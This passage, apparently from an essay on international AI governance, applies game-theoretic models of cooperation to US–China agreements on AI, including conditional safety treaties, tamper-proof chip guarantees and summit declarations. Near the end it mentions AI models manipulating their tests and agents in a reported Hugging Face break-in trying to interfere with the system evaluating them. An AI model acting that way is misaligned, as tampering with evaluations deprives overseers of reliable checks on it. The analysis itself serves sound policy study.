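| 10% | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 7.7 years |

Patient states can therefore manage with slower inspections but may take longer to agree. Earlier theorists had mostly noticed that patience makes agreements easier to enforce.

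The delay isn't inevitable, because the model also has equilibria in which one side gives in sooner. The model also allows only two deals, and a compromise worth 0.5 to each side would end the wait. The compromise would be easier to enforce too, because neither side would have a bad deal to escape. At a 10% discount rate, it would hold with response times of up to 5.1 years. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction when states can split the difference. Long delays can still occur if neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each can hold out to show that it can do without one. The state that loses less from having no deal then holds out longer and tends to win, which fits Krasner's argument about power.

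### Holding out, or not interested?

Some cases that look like deadlock can be read differently under this model. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were instead holding out for better terms. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He saw the race as costly but expected the Soviets to give in first.

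Trump's refusal to slow AI down could reflect deadlock, in which his government doesn't want any limit, or holding out, in which it would accept a limit on its own terms and may expect to get better terms as export controls slow its rival. He hasn't publicly named any conditions, but that doesn't settle which it is, because a negotiator who is holding out has a reason to hide what he would accept.

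The record of past negotiations seems to support Fearon. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite, the hardest questions in their first talks on strategic arms were which missiles to include and how many each side could have. But Fearon warns against relying on such records. States seldom bargain seriously over a deal they think they can't enforce, so the negotiations we can study involve more haggling over terms, and less fear of cheating, than we would find across all cooperation problems.

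His claim about patience has been tested less. Leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure, so he compares broad groups of cases. Border disputes, where a settlement should last for generations, often drag on, while governments quickly agree on joint currency interventions that last a few weeks. This fits the model's prediction, but land also differs from currencies in other ways, including how strongly voters feel about it.

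The four types are still useful for showing whether bargaining or enforcement is likely to be harder. Fearon accepts that a few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, are largely self-enforcing. A shared definition of an AI incident would probably be self-enforcing too, and most of the difficulty would be in agreeing on the wording. A limit on training would be hard both to negotiate and to enforce.

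Sometimes the phases overlap, and states bargain over enforcement itself. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and they mainly disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow and how to conduct them. They settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere without inspectors. Negotiators on AI could get stuck on how many data centres to open to inspectors, and might do better to begin with a rule that needs no visits.

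### When each side also has private evidence

Governments may disagree about terms and also have different information about which terms would work. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, finds that these two difficulties interfere with each other, so an arrangement can deal with one but not both.

Suppose two states are choosing between safety tests A and B. One test is better at catching dangerous models, and only state 1 has evidence about which one. Each state gains 4 if both use the better test and 2 if both use the worse one. State 1's companies already use A, so state 1 gains an extra 3 from choosing A.

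If the evidence favours B, state 1 gets 4 by reporting it honestly and 2 + 3 = 5 by claiming that it favours A. State 1 therefore recommends A whatever the evidence shows, and state 2 learns nothing from its advice. The states could avoid the dispute by tossing a coin, but they would ignore the evidence and choose the worse test half the time. If they instead promised to follow the evidence, state 1 would have a reason to misreport it.

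Paying state 1 more than 1 whenever the two states chose B would make honesty worthwhile in this example. But state 2 would have to know how much state 1 would lose by switching, and state 1 has a reason to exaggerate the loss. Scientific exchanges between rivals could have the same problem. A government whose companies would benefit from a particular test has a reason to present the evidence for it selectively, even if it sincerely wants safer AI.

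### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Bargaining is harder still when a state cares how much its rival gains. In the 1980s Joseph Grieco argued that a state may reject a deal it would gain from if its partner would gain more. International relations scholars call this the problem of *relative gains*.

We can represent this concern by subtracting k times the rival's payoff from a state's own. In the stag hunt with R, T, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 1, joint restraint is then worth 4 − 4k to each state, and going ahead alone is worth 3 − k, because the rival gets 1. Going ahead alone is better once k is above 1/3, so a moderate concern about the rival's gains can turn an assurance problem into a collaboration problem. When k reaches 1, only the margin over the rival matters, and the states have no reason to cooperate, as in the fishing example.

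Robert Powell explained why k might be high even for a state that cares only about its own welfare. Such a state has reason to worry about a rival's gains if the rival could later use them to attack with few losses. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argue that whether relative gains matter depends on the number of major powers and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect if cooperation brings large absolute gains, or if more than two states are involved.

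The number of states matters because a deal can put its members ahead of outsiders. Suppose each state cares only about its margin over the average rival. If A and B are the only states, a deal that gives each of them 1 unit of benefit puts neither ahead, so neither has a reason to sign. If there is a third, equally strong state, C, that stays out, A gains 1 unit while its rivals gain 0.5 on average, so A moves ahead by 0.5. C falls behind by 1, which gives it a reason to join.

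The United States and China are close to the two-state case, because no other country is near enough to the frontier to act as C. They may also expect superintelligence to favour attack, or to give the winner most of the benefits, and either belief would raise k. A third frontier state might make relative gains less of an obstacle, but it would be another party to bargain with and inspect.

Fearon doubts that relative gains block many deals by themselves. States could often divide the benefits in a way that preserved the existing balance of power, and would fail to reach a deal only if they couldn't agree on the division. He also finds little evidence that the trade negotiators Grieco studied feared military threats or economic extortion, and they may just have wanted better terms. The worry about relative gains is more plausible for AI, where it would be hard to design a division that kept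 the balance because nobody knows which permitted research would lead to the next big advance.

### One leading state and many smaller ones

Some AI agreements would need many members. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) model a leading state that asks others to help produce a public good, such as protection from a shared danger. The leader demands the same effort from every member of its coalition. The burden of that effort is the same for every member, but a larger state produces more with it. If any member shirks, everyone stops contributing for a fixed time.

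In their main simulations, a state of size w that makes effort a produces w × a^0.9 at a cost of a^1.15. An effort of 2 costs 2.22. A state of size 0.5 gets back 0.93 from its own contribution, while a state of size 0.1 gets back only 0.19, so small states are the first to drop out when the leader asks for more. A larger leader gains more from high effort, so it demands more and accepts a smaller coalition.

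The table shows the average results when the other states' sizes add up to 2.

| | Leader of size 0.65 | Leader of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Many small states:** effort demanded | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| **Many small states:** total size of coalition | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| **Fewer, more equal states:** effort demanded | 5.04 | 7.40 |
| **Fewer, more equal states:** total size of coalition | 1.25 | 1.09 |

A large leader also finds it harder to threaten to stop contributing, since it would lose so much itself. It will tend to exclude free riders from the benefits if it can do so easily. Otherwise, it has a strong reason to fund institutions that catch them sooner.

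If the model applies to AI, a United States with a large lead would either gather a few capable countries under demanding rules or trade access to chips, AI models and markets for compliance. As its lead shrank, agreements would include more countries and require less of them. The exemptions that Japan and the Netherlands received from American chip rules resemble a trade of access for compliance. The network of testing institutes fits less well, because it has ten members with few obligations even though American companies dominate AI. However, the United States has not really used the network to demand contributions.

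These predictions are tentative. Stone and colleagues call the link between a large leader and deep cooperation a new proposition that they could not yet verify. Their result also requires the leader to demand roughly the same of every country, since a leader that could set a separate quota for each could get them all to join. Above all, the model has only one leader. It may describe how Washington would organise its allies, but China is too powerful to be one of the smaller states that decide whether to accept American terms.

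### From types of problem to features of design

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offer a way to keep the insight behind the types without assigning each issue to only one. They treat incentives to cheat, disagreement over terms, the number of parties and uncertainty as separate difficulties that can occur together, each mild or severe. In their account, states deliberately design institutions to deal with these difficulties. Their main conjectures are about who can join, how many issues the institution covers, how much work a central body does, how much control each member has, and how easily members can adjust the arrangement.

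| More severe difficulty | Expected design |
|---|---|
| Incentives to cheat | Restricted membership, more issues, a stronger central body |
| Disagreement over terms | Wider membership, more issues, more flexibility |
| Many parties | More issues, a stronger central body, less control for each member, less flexibility |
| Uncertainty about what others are doing | A stronger central body |
| Uncertainty about future conditions | A stronger central body, more control for each member, more flexibility |

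A limit on AI training would involve strong incentives to cheat and a serious disagreement over terms. Under the conjectures, the first problem favours a small club and the second a large one, and there is no rule for weighing them against each other. The conjectures more clearly favour flexible terms, because governments know little about how AI will develop and disagree about who should bear the burden of a limit.

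The project's contributors tested these ideas largely through case studies. A good case study can show that a design suited its purpose, but it is weaker evidence that states generally choose designs that way. Koremenos later examined a random sample of international agreements and found that about half had provisions for settling disputes. These provisions were more common where states had incentives to cheat or faced serious uncertainty, as the approach predicts. But a sample of agreements leaves out the cases where states failed to agree, so it is better evidence of what form arrangements take than of whether states reach them.

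Another reason for states to bargain hard over design is that institutions are difficult to change later. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Germany and Japan have never reversed the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the UN Security Council. For the same reason, a country that is behind in AI today might refuse a voting rule based on present strength.

### What a government can promise

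All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. But negotiators need support at home, and each new offer may require another round of persuading agencies, legislators and companies. Fearon suggests that this can make compromise proposals hard to produce, which would help explain why governments so often repeat old positions and wait.

Domestic political limits can also speed up a deal. In 1967, negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. His administration had not asked Congress for an extension, so other governments could no longer expect to get better terms by waiting.

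A promise is less valuable if the next government may abandon it. Suppose there is a 25% chance over four years, or about 3.5% in each six-month period, that a new American administration drops a limit on training, and that both countries then race regardless of what they did before. A state that valued the next period at 0.9 times the present one would now value it at 0.9 × 0.965, or about 0.87. With a temptation of 10, a state keeps the limit only if this value is at least 0.875, so an agreement that would have held at 0.9 would now fail. By Fearon's logic, the same instability should make bargaining quicker, because states gain less by holding out for a better deal that may not last.

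An American AI rule made by executive order can easily be undone. In January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that had required companies to tell the government about the training of their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. A foreign government that had counted on Washington having this information could not have accused the United States of breaking an international promise, because the United States had made none. An act of Congress or a ratified treaty would have been harder to undo, but much harder to get approved.

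The order also illustrates that a government can keep a promise to restrain private laboratories only if it has the legal power to do so and finds out when they disobey. The political scientist Robert Putnam called it *involuntary defection* when a government wants to keep a promise but can't.

Suppose a country has five leading AI companies, and each has a 2% chance of secretly breaking the limit in any six months. The chance that none of them breaks it in five years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the other country responded to the first breach by leaving the agreement permanently, as in the simplest repeated game, the agreement would probably collapse within five years even if neither government cheated.

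China's government has more authority over its companies and doesn't face competitive elections, so it may be better able to deliver what it promises. But foreign governments would have fewer independent courts, journalists and legislators to help them find out whether it had. Either government could also order a breach and blame a company for it. The other side could make this kind of cheating safe by forgiving every breach that looks like a company's fault, but if it forgives none, one reckless laboratory can end the agreement.

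## How the design of an agreement can change the problem

Negotiators can choose many terms of an agreement, including whether to forgive a breach. Each term affects what states get by keeping the agreement, breaking it or staying out, so a well-chosen term can turn a collaboration problem into an assurance problem.

The economist Scott Barrett has studied such clauses in environmental treaties, and the same reasoning applies to other dangers that cross borders. Suppose ten states can each adopt a safety measure, such as holding back a risky kind of AI system. Each state that does so gives up 4 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself.

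A state that acts alone gets 1 − 4 = −3. If all ten act, each gets 10 − 4 = 6, but a state that doesn't act while the other nine do gets 9. Whatever the others do, a state gains 3 by not acting, so nobody acts and everyone gets 0.

### A treaty that needs everyone

Now suppose the states write a treaty that binds its members only if all ten join. A state that refuses can no longer benefit from the efforts of the other nine, because its refusal releases them from the treaty, so it gets 0 instead of 6. Joining is also safe, since the treaty has no effect if anyone else stays out. Full membership is therefore stable, even though the safety measure costs as much as before.

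The weak point is the threat to dissolve the treaty. If one state leaves, the other nine get 9 − 4 = 5 each by carrying on and 0 by giving up, so they would rather carry on, and the state thinking of leaving knows this.

| Members | Each member gets | If one leaves, each of the rest gets | Do the rest carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | They are indifferent |
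| 4 | 0 | −1 | No |

A coalition of six or more loses members because each can leave and still benefit from the others' efforts. A coalition of five is stable if the remaining four would give up after a departure. If those four would carry on, one member leaves and the coalition stays at four. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 5.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reached a similarly pessimistic result with two more general models, in which treaties improved little on what states would have done anyway. He later added that cooperation is often hardest when states have the most to gain from it. The ten-state example shows the same pattern. If the measure costs 8.5, nine states form a stable coalition and secure 90% of the possible gains. If it costs 1.5, the possible gains are much larger, but only two states cooperate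 and they secure 20% of them.

People don't always behave like the states in this model. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports experiments in which players voted on how many had to join for the agreement to take effect. The clause worked very well when the best result required everyone to join. When it required only some of the players, they often blocked coalitions that would have been profitable, possibly because they resented the free riders. Governments might likewise reject a treaty that gave members a payoff of 1 and outsiders 5.

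A participation clause is more believable between two states than among three or more. In the fishing-ground game, a state whose partner leaves gets 1 by continuing alone and 2 by giving up, so it will give up. The United States and China could therefore credibly say that a limit binds each only if it binds both. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, stresses the difference between games with two players and games with three or more. With three or more, states that have been cheated may prefer renegotiating to carrying out a punishment that also hurts them.

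Barrett also argues that a treaty that can deter states from staying out can deter cheating without further measures. The worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, and smaller offences need smaller punishments. But this assumes that other members notice the offence, as they would if a state left the treaty. They might not notice if it trained a model in secret. A participation clause would help to bring both frontier states into an AI treaty but would do little to stop them from cheating once they had joined.

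### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes that 24 countries negotiated it and every UN member later ratified it. Barrett attributes much of this success to a rule barring members from trading the chemicals with non-members.

We can add a similar rule to the ten-state example. Suppose each member stops trading with each outsider, which lowers the outsider's payoff by 1 and the member's by 0.5.

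| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

An outsider still benefits from the members' efforts, but its lost trade cancels the benefit. Once six others have joined, a state does better by joining too. Barrett compares this to a coordination game. It is an assurance problem in Martin's terms, because every state prefers full membership to an empty treaty but none wants to join alone.

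The members must also be willing to restrict trade. If one state stays out, each of the other nine loses 0.5 by refusing to trade with it, so they may be tempted to trade with it anyway. Barrett thinks the threat was credible for ozone mainly because of *leakage*, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. If each member would lose 0.8 from leakage, it loses less by refusing to trade. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that this worked.

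*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to other advantages of the protocol: reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, strong scientific agreement and a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer). The benefits were large enough to justify action by some influential states even if others did nothing, so those states did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Downs and colleagues also found that most of the cuts came before ratification, which suggests that the trade rule did more to bring in the remaining countries than to start the cuts.

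### Could chips, models or markets do the same?

Advanced chips look like the closest AI equivalent. If treaty members limited training, developers might move to data centres in non-member countries. Refusing to sell chips to those countries would help protect the members' own limits, so the refusal would be credible for the same reason as in the ozone case.

The United States could withhold chips with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. That would put pressure on most countries, and on China to the extent that it can't make its own chips. It would put no pressure on the United States unless its suppliers turned against it, which seems unlikely while they depend on it for security.

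Existing controls also lack what made the Montreal rule work, which was that a country could escape the restrictions by joining. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the American controls of October 2022 as an attempt to slow China's progress. If a country can't buy the chips even after accepting a safety rule, the controls give it no extra reason to accept one. Washington would have to promise to sell to China if China joined, and a government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would be reluctant to make that promise.

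Even then, China could buy chips for two years, then leave the agreement and keep them. Access to models is easier to withdraw because a company can close a foreign customer's account at any time. But the threat of losing access is weak against a country with good models of its own, and nobody can recall a model that a developer has released for anyone to download.

Trade restrictions could put some pressure on both frontier states. The EU already bars AI systems that don't comply with its AI Act. Robert Trager and others propose an international organisation that would certify countries that enforced its safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, think this could be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both took part. The incentive does less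 to explain why those two would join in the first place.

Negotiators would also have to keep the restrictions narrow. Barrett doubts that trade sanctions would work well for climate change, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases and customs officers can't calculate the emissions behind every product. A ban on everything made with the help of AI would have the same problem, but a ban on chips or direct access to models would be easier to apply.

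### Which payoffs the AI proposals change

Several proposals for AI try to change the payoffs in other ways. The types of cooperation problem given below are judgments about what each design would do if it worked.

| Design | Main change | Starts from | Aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause that depends on test results | Restraint costs less on average, which raises R | Collaboration, or deadlock over a permanent limit | Assurance |
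| Guarantees built into chips | Others respond sooner to cheating, which lowers T | Collaboration | Assurance |
| Shared safety knowledge | Precautions become cheaper | Collaboration | No problem left to solve |
| Shared benefits | Cooperation becomes worth more, or losing becomes less bad | Collaboration or suasion | Assurance |
| Agreed warning signs and brakes | Cheating costs more, and the rule covers only dangers both sides fear | Collaboration | Assurance |

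### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a *conditional AI safety treaty*, which would apply to civilian and military models. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would trigger audits of the model and of its developer's security and management. Public bodies such as the AI safety institutes would test the model during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause.

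A state can expect to lose less from a conditional pause than from a permanent one. Suppose stopping would mean giving up benefits worth 4, and there is a 25% chance that tests will show the next models to be too dangerous. The state loses 4 for certain under a permanent pause, but only 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average under a treaty that requires a pause only if the models fail the tests. A government that doubts the danger may accept the conditional treaty because it expects the models to pass. If they fail, going ahead should also look less attractive.

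The treaty depends on tests that detect the danger in time and whose results both sides trust. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and they quote the UK institute's warning that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. The proposals they review set the computing threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and the institutes would have to keep revising it as algorithms improved.

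Who does the testing is a further problem. Institutes may be able to get deep access and security clearance only for models built in their own country, so other countries would have to accept their results. American and Chinese institutes could each end up deciding whether their own country's companies must pause. A government that wanted to race could then be tempted to run weak tests, as it could under a costly testing standard.

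Some parts of the treaty are more developed than the treaty as a whole. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, which shows that public bodies in two friendly countries can examine a company's model together. No two governments have tried an arrangement in which one country's test results trigger a pause in the other.

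Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both frontier states at present, because the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. A conditional treaty makes restraint less of a sacrifice, but it doesn't remove China's objection, because its most important tests need that access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter arrangement that limits dangerous research and the scale of training until development can proceed safely. It depends less on tests that detect danger, but each state would have to give up much more at the start.

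### Chips that check or enforce the rules

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would build inspection into AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. The processor could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing went into a model, without revealing the model. It could also block computations that break a rule.

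Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of agreement that could use these devices. In a *verification-based* agreement, the chips only report, and states themselves must respond to cheating. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips enforce the rules, and changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most of the parties. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the verification-based agreement would give the first state to defect a smaller advantage, even though the ruleset-based one sounds stronger.

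In their model, cooperation is worth 1 to each of two states. Winning an uncontrolled race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, p must be below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%, for the agreement to hold. Under a verification-based agreement, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects cheating, so p might stay near 50%. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the locks could race while its rival's chips stayed locked. If that raised p to 85%, defecting would be worth about 1.15 and the agreement would fail.

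The ruleset has an advantage if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, because even a quick response would then come too late. Aarne and Petrie think this is currently implausible.

Their result is sensitive to W, the value of winning. If W is 2, p must stay below 56%, so detection has to be fairly fast. They also admit that treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. If defeat is worth 0.3, the limit in the original example falls from 74% to about 68%, because a state has less to lose by gambling.

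The leader may not want to sign. With W at 1.5, a state with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leader.

All this assumes that the devices work and that rivals trust them. Each government would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. International staff would also have to watch the factories. If a state tampered with 1,000 devices and the staff closely examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of the altered devices. A state that needed only a few compromised devices, for instance to steal a finished model, would probably escape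 this check.

Companies already make secure processors and tamper-resistant parts, but mostly for commercial uses where attackers are less determined than a foreign government would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips that show signs of tampering could be one to five years away. It says the secure processor and the tamper-proof case are likely to be the difficult parts of a full flexHEG. Ordinary chips already in use would also need tracking for years, since a state could stockpile them. The devices might therefore support a later agreement, but they could not be used to check one signed now.

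### Sharing safety knowledge and benefits

In the ten-state example, the measure costs 4 and gives the state that adopts it only 1. Suppose one state discovers a way to get the same result for 0.8 and tells everyone. Each state now gains 0.2 by adopting the measure even if no other state does, so the states no longer need an agreement.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, discusses how a powerful state may gain enough from such discoveries to pay for them alone, even though free-riding discourages spending on safety. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a *privileged group*. The United States, for example, might develop a safety technique mainly to protect Americans and then lose very little by publishing it.

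This works only if the technique is cheap to use and doesn't also make models more capable. Much of the knowledge institutes have shared so far is about testing, which helps governments find a problem but may not make it cheaper to fix.

Better safety techniques could also make a pause harder to keep. In Aarne and Petrie's model with W at 2, when a race carries a 33% risk of catastrophe, the agreement survives only if the first defector's chance of winning is at most 75%. If shared knowledge cuts the risk to 10%, that limit falls to 56%. Sharing the knowledge may still be worthwhile, since the race would be much less dangerous if the agreement failed.

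Sharing benefits narrows the gap between winning and losing a race. If the winner had to pass 0.5 to the loser, winning would fall from 2 to 1.5 and losing would rise from 0 to 0.5. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the limit on p would rise from 56% to 61%. The effect is modest because a better outcome for the loser also makes racing less risky. Benefits that states lose by defecting, such as a share in a joint laboratory, would do more. If these made cooperation worth 1.2 instead of 1, the limit would rise from 56% to 67%.

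The main difficulty is trusting the leader to share once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG devices could let a state place a model on another country's chips in a form that the state couldn't take back and the recipient couldn't copy or alter. The leader could then transfer a model instead of promising to share later, but this would give the recipient lasting use of a powerful system. No frontier state appears to have offered such a deal.

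### Warning signs, brakes and no trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate without trust or shared values, because neither would benefit from losing control of its AI.

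She would have them agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of work must slow or stop when the signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her examples include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing. The restrictions would apply before a model had the dangerous ability, since afterwards might be too late. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying becomes the better choice.

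Some evidence supports the common interest she relies on. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that rules in China, California and elsewhere have begun to converge on similar dangers and on prompt reporting of serious incidents. But a government that regulates its own companies may still refuse to let a rival's complaint stop their work.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that the warning signs would have to be precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* concludes that groups may act together to avoid a tipping point only once they know its position to within 10% to 30%. Even when the warning was fairly narrow, groups contributed too little to be sure of avoiding disaster. Nobody can locate the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable nearly that precisely, and the players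 in these games weren't rivals who could profit from crossing the threshold first.

A warning may also come just when the temptation to continue is greatest. A leader whose systems are close to improving themselves may be confident of winning the race, and would then slow down only if the warning made it much more afraid of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in was a rough early test. Wagman notes that the agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, which resembles one of her warning signs. That September, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel but not on any brakes. This shows that an alarming event alone was not enough to make them agree to brakes. It doesn't show that they would have ignored an agreed signal, because they had not promised any brakes beforehand.

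Penalties would have to make up the difference, but few penalties deter a superpower. One option is to collect the penalty in advance. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a fund whose refunds give countries a reason to join, stay and comply. In an AI version, each state could leave a deposit with a party that both trusted, and lose it if caught cheating. If T is 4 and R is 3, a state gains 1 by cheating once. With a deposit of 1.5 and an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be 1.2, more than the gain. The deposit would have to be far larger if cheating could win a state control of superintelligence.

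### When a weak agreement is worse than none

In the fishing-ground game, a state that keeps to the agreed limit gets 3 if its partner does the same and 1 if its partner cheats. Without an agreement, it gets 2. An agreement that nobody can check therefore makes an honest state better off, on average, only if its partner is more than 50% likely to comply. The state that trusts the agreement is in the most danger, because it stops preparing for a race that its rival has already begun.

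An agreement can also harm both sides if it collapses. Under a verification-based agreement, states would still own large numbers of chips they could use for forbidden work at any moment. Aarne and Petrie call this a *compute overhang* and warn that a breakdown could start an extremely fast race. Suppose a lasting agreement is worth 3 to each side, a race that began without any agreement is worth 2, and a race after a collapse is worth only 0.5. Signing is then worthwhile only if the agreement has more than a 60% chance of lasting, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.

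A ruleset would slow the collapse because the chips would still block forbidden work, but it would also hold back the honest side if the other had escaped it. Capping the total number of chips would reduce the overhang without this risk, but would burden ordinary users more. States could also agree on what happens after a suspicious event short of proven cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. That might save an agreement after a small breach, though the discovery of one secret data centre would leave the other side wondering how many more there were.

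## Do the arrangements formed since 2023 fit the theory?

Since 2023 governments have mostly written declarations, set up expert bodies and started dialogues, and they have turned down more demanding proposals. No AI agreement between governments yet uses deposits, power meters or locks built into chips.

A fair test of the theory includes the proposals that governments refused as well as the arrangements they signed. It classifies each one by type of cooperation problem, using evidence from before anyone knew the result, such as the Chinese scepticism in Geneva two years before the incident channel.

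We also have to decide when an arrangement has formed. If 20 states ask the United States and China to accept inspections, the 20 have agreed with each other, but the rule they want doesn't exist until the two frontier states accept it.

Two results would count against the theory. If governments rejected coordination proposals as often as collaboration proposals when both demanded equally little of them, the type of cooperation problem would not affect which arrangements form. If rules that each side gains by breaking lasted for years without monitoring, or simple conventions came with heavy penalties, the type of problem would not explain how arrangements are designed. Even if neither result appeared, the theory would be unnecessary if a simpler explanation predicted the same arrangements.

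### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not require any of them to change what their companies did. According to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

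South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. The United States signed the ministers' statement, but China, which took part in the summit, did not. Sixteen companies separately promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

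The ministers had hoped to make progress on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but governments had not agreed on any by then. The plan was partly a collaboration problem, because a threshold sets the point at which a government's own companies ought to stop, and a government whose companies were close to that point would want a higher one. In other respects, it looks like an easy coordination proposal that failed, since a definition takes little effort to write. The change of American administration in January 2025 may also explain the failure, whatever the type of problem.

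About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, although the statement would have required almost nothing of them. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Britain's complaint was partly that the statement required too little, which is evidence that low demands alone don't explain whether countries join.

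At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. The same American administration had refused another undemanding statement a year earlier. The New Delhi text put more weight on spreading the benefits of AI, which was easier to reconcile with the administration's dislike of regulation. The administration may also have wanted to please India.

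### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more choice about how to deal with private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security. Members will report to each other on what they have done, but the treaty has no penalties.

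The theory would not predict penalties here. A government that uses AI to discriminate against its own citizens mainly harms them, so other members lose little and have little reason to punish it. But a government that only wanted a treaty that required little of it would also leave out penalties and insist on exemptions, so this case fits both explanations.

The treaty takes effect after five countries have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. This participation clause is much weaker than the one in Barrett's ten-state example, where one refusal would release everybody. A country that stays out can expect five others to go ahead anyway. Even so, the treaty had not reached five ratifications a year after it opened for signature. Governments signed quickly but were slow to ratify, as we would expect if the burden of complying held them back.

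The membership also reflects an older disagreement about what AI policy is for. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that Western governments and campaigners had treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to discuss how it could speed up their development. A human rights treaty was therefore likely to appeal more to Western governments.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

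In 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network to build countries' skills and a global fund for AI. It also considered whether the world needed an international AI agency. These proposals are useful to compare because the same experts made them to the same governments at the same time.

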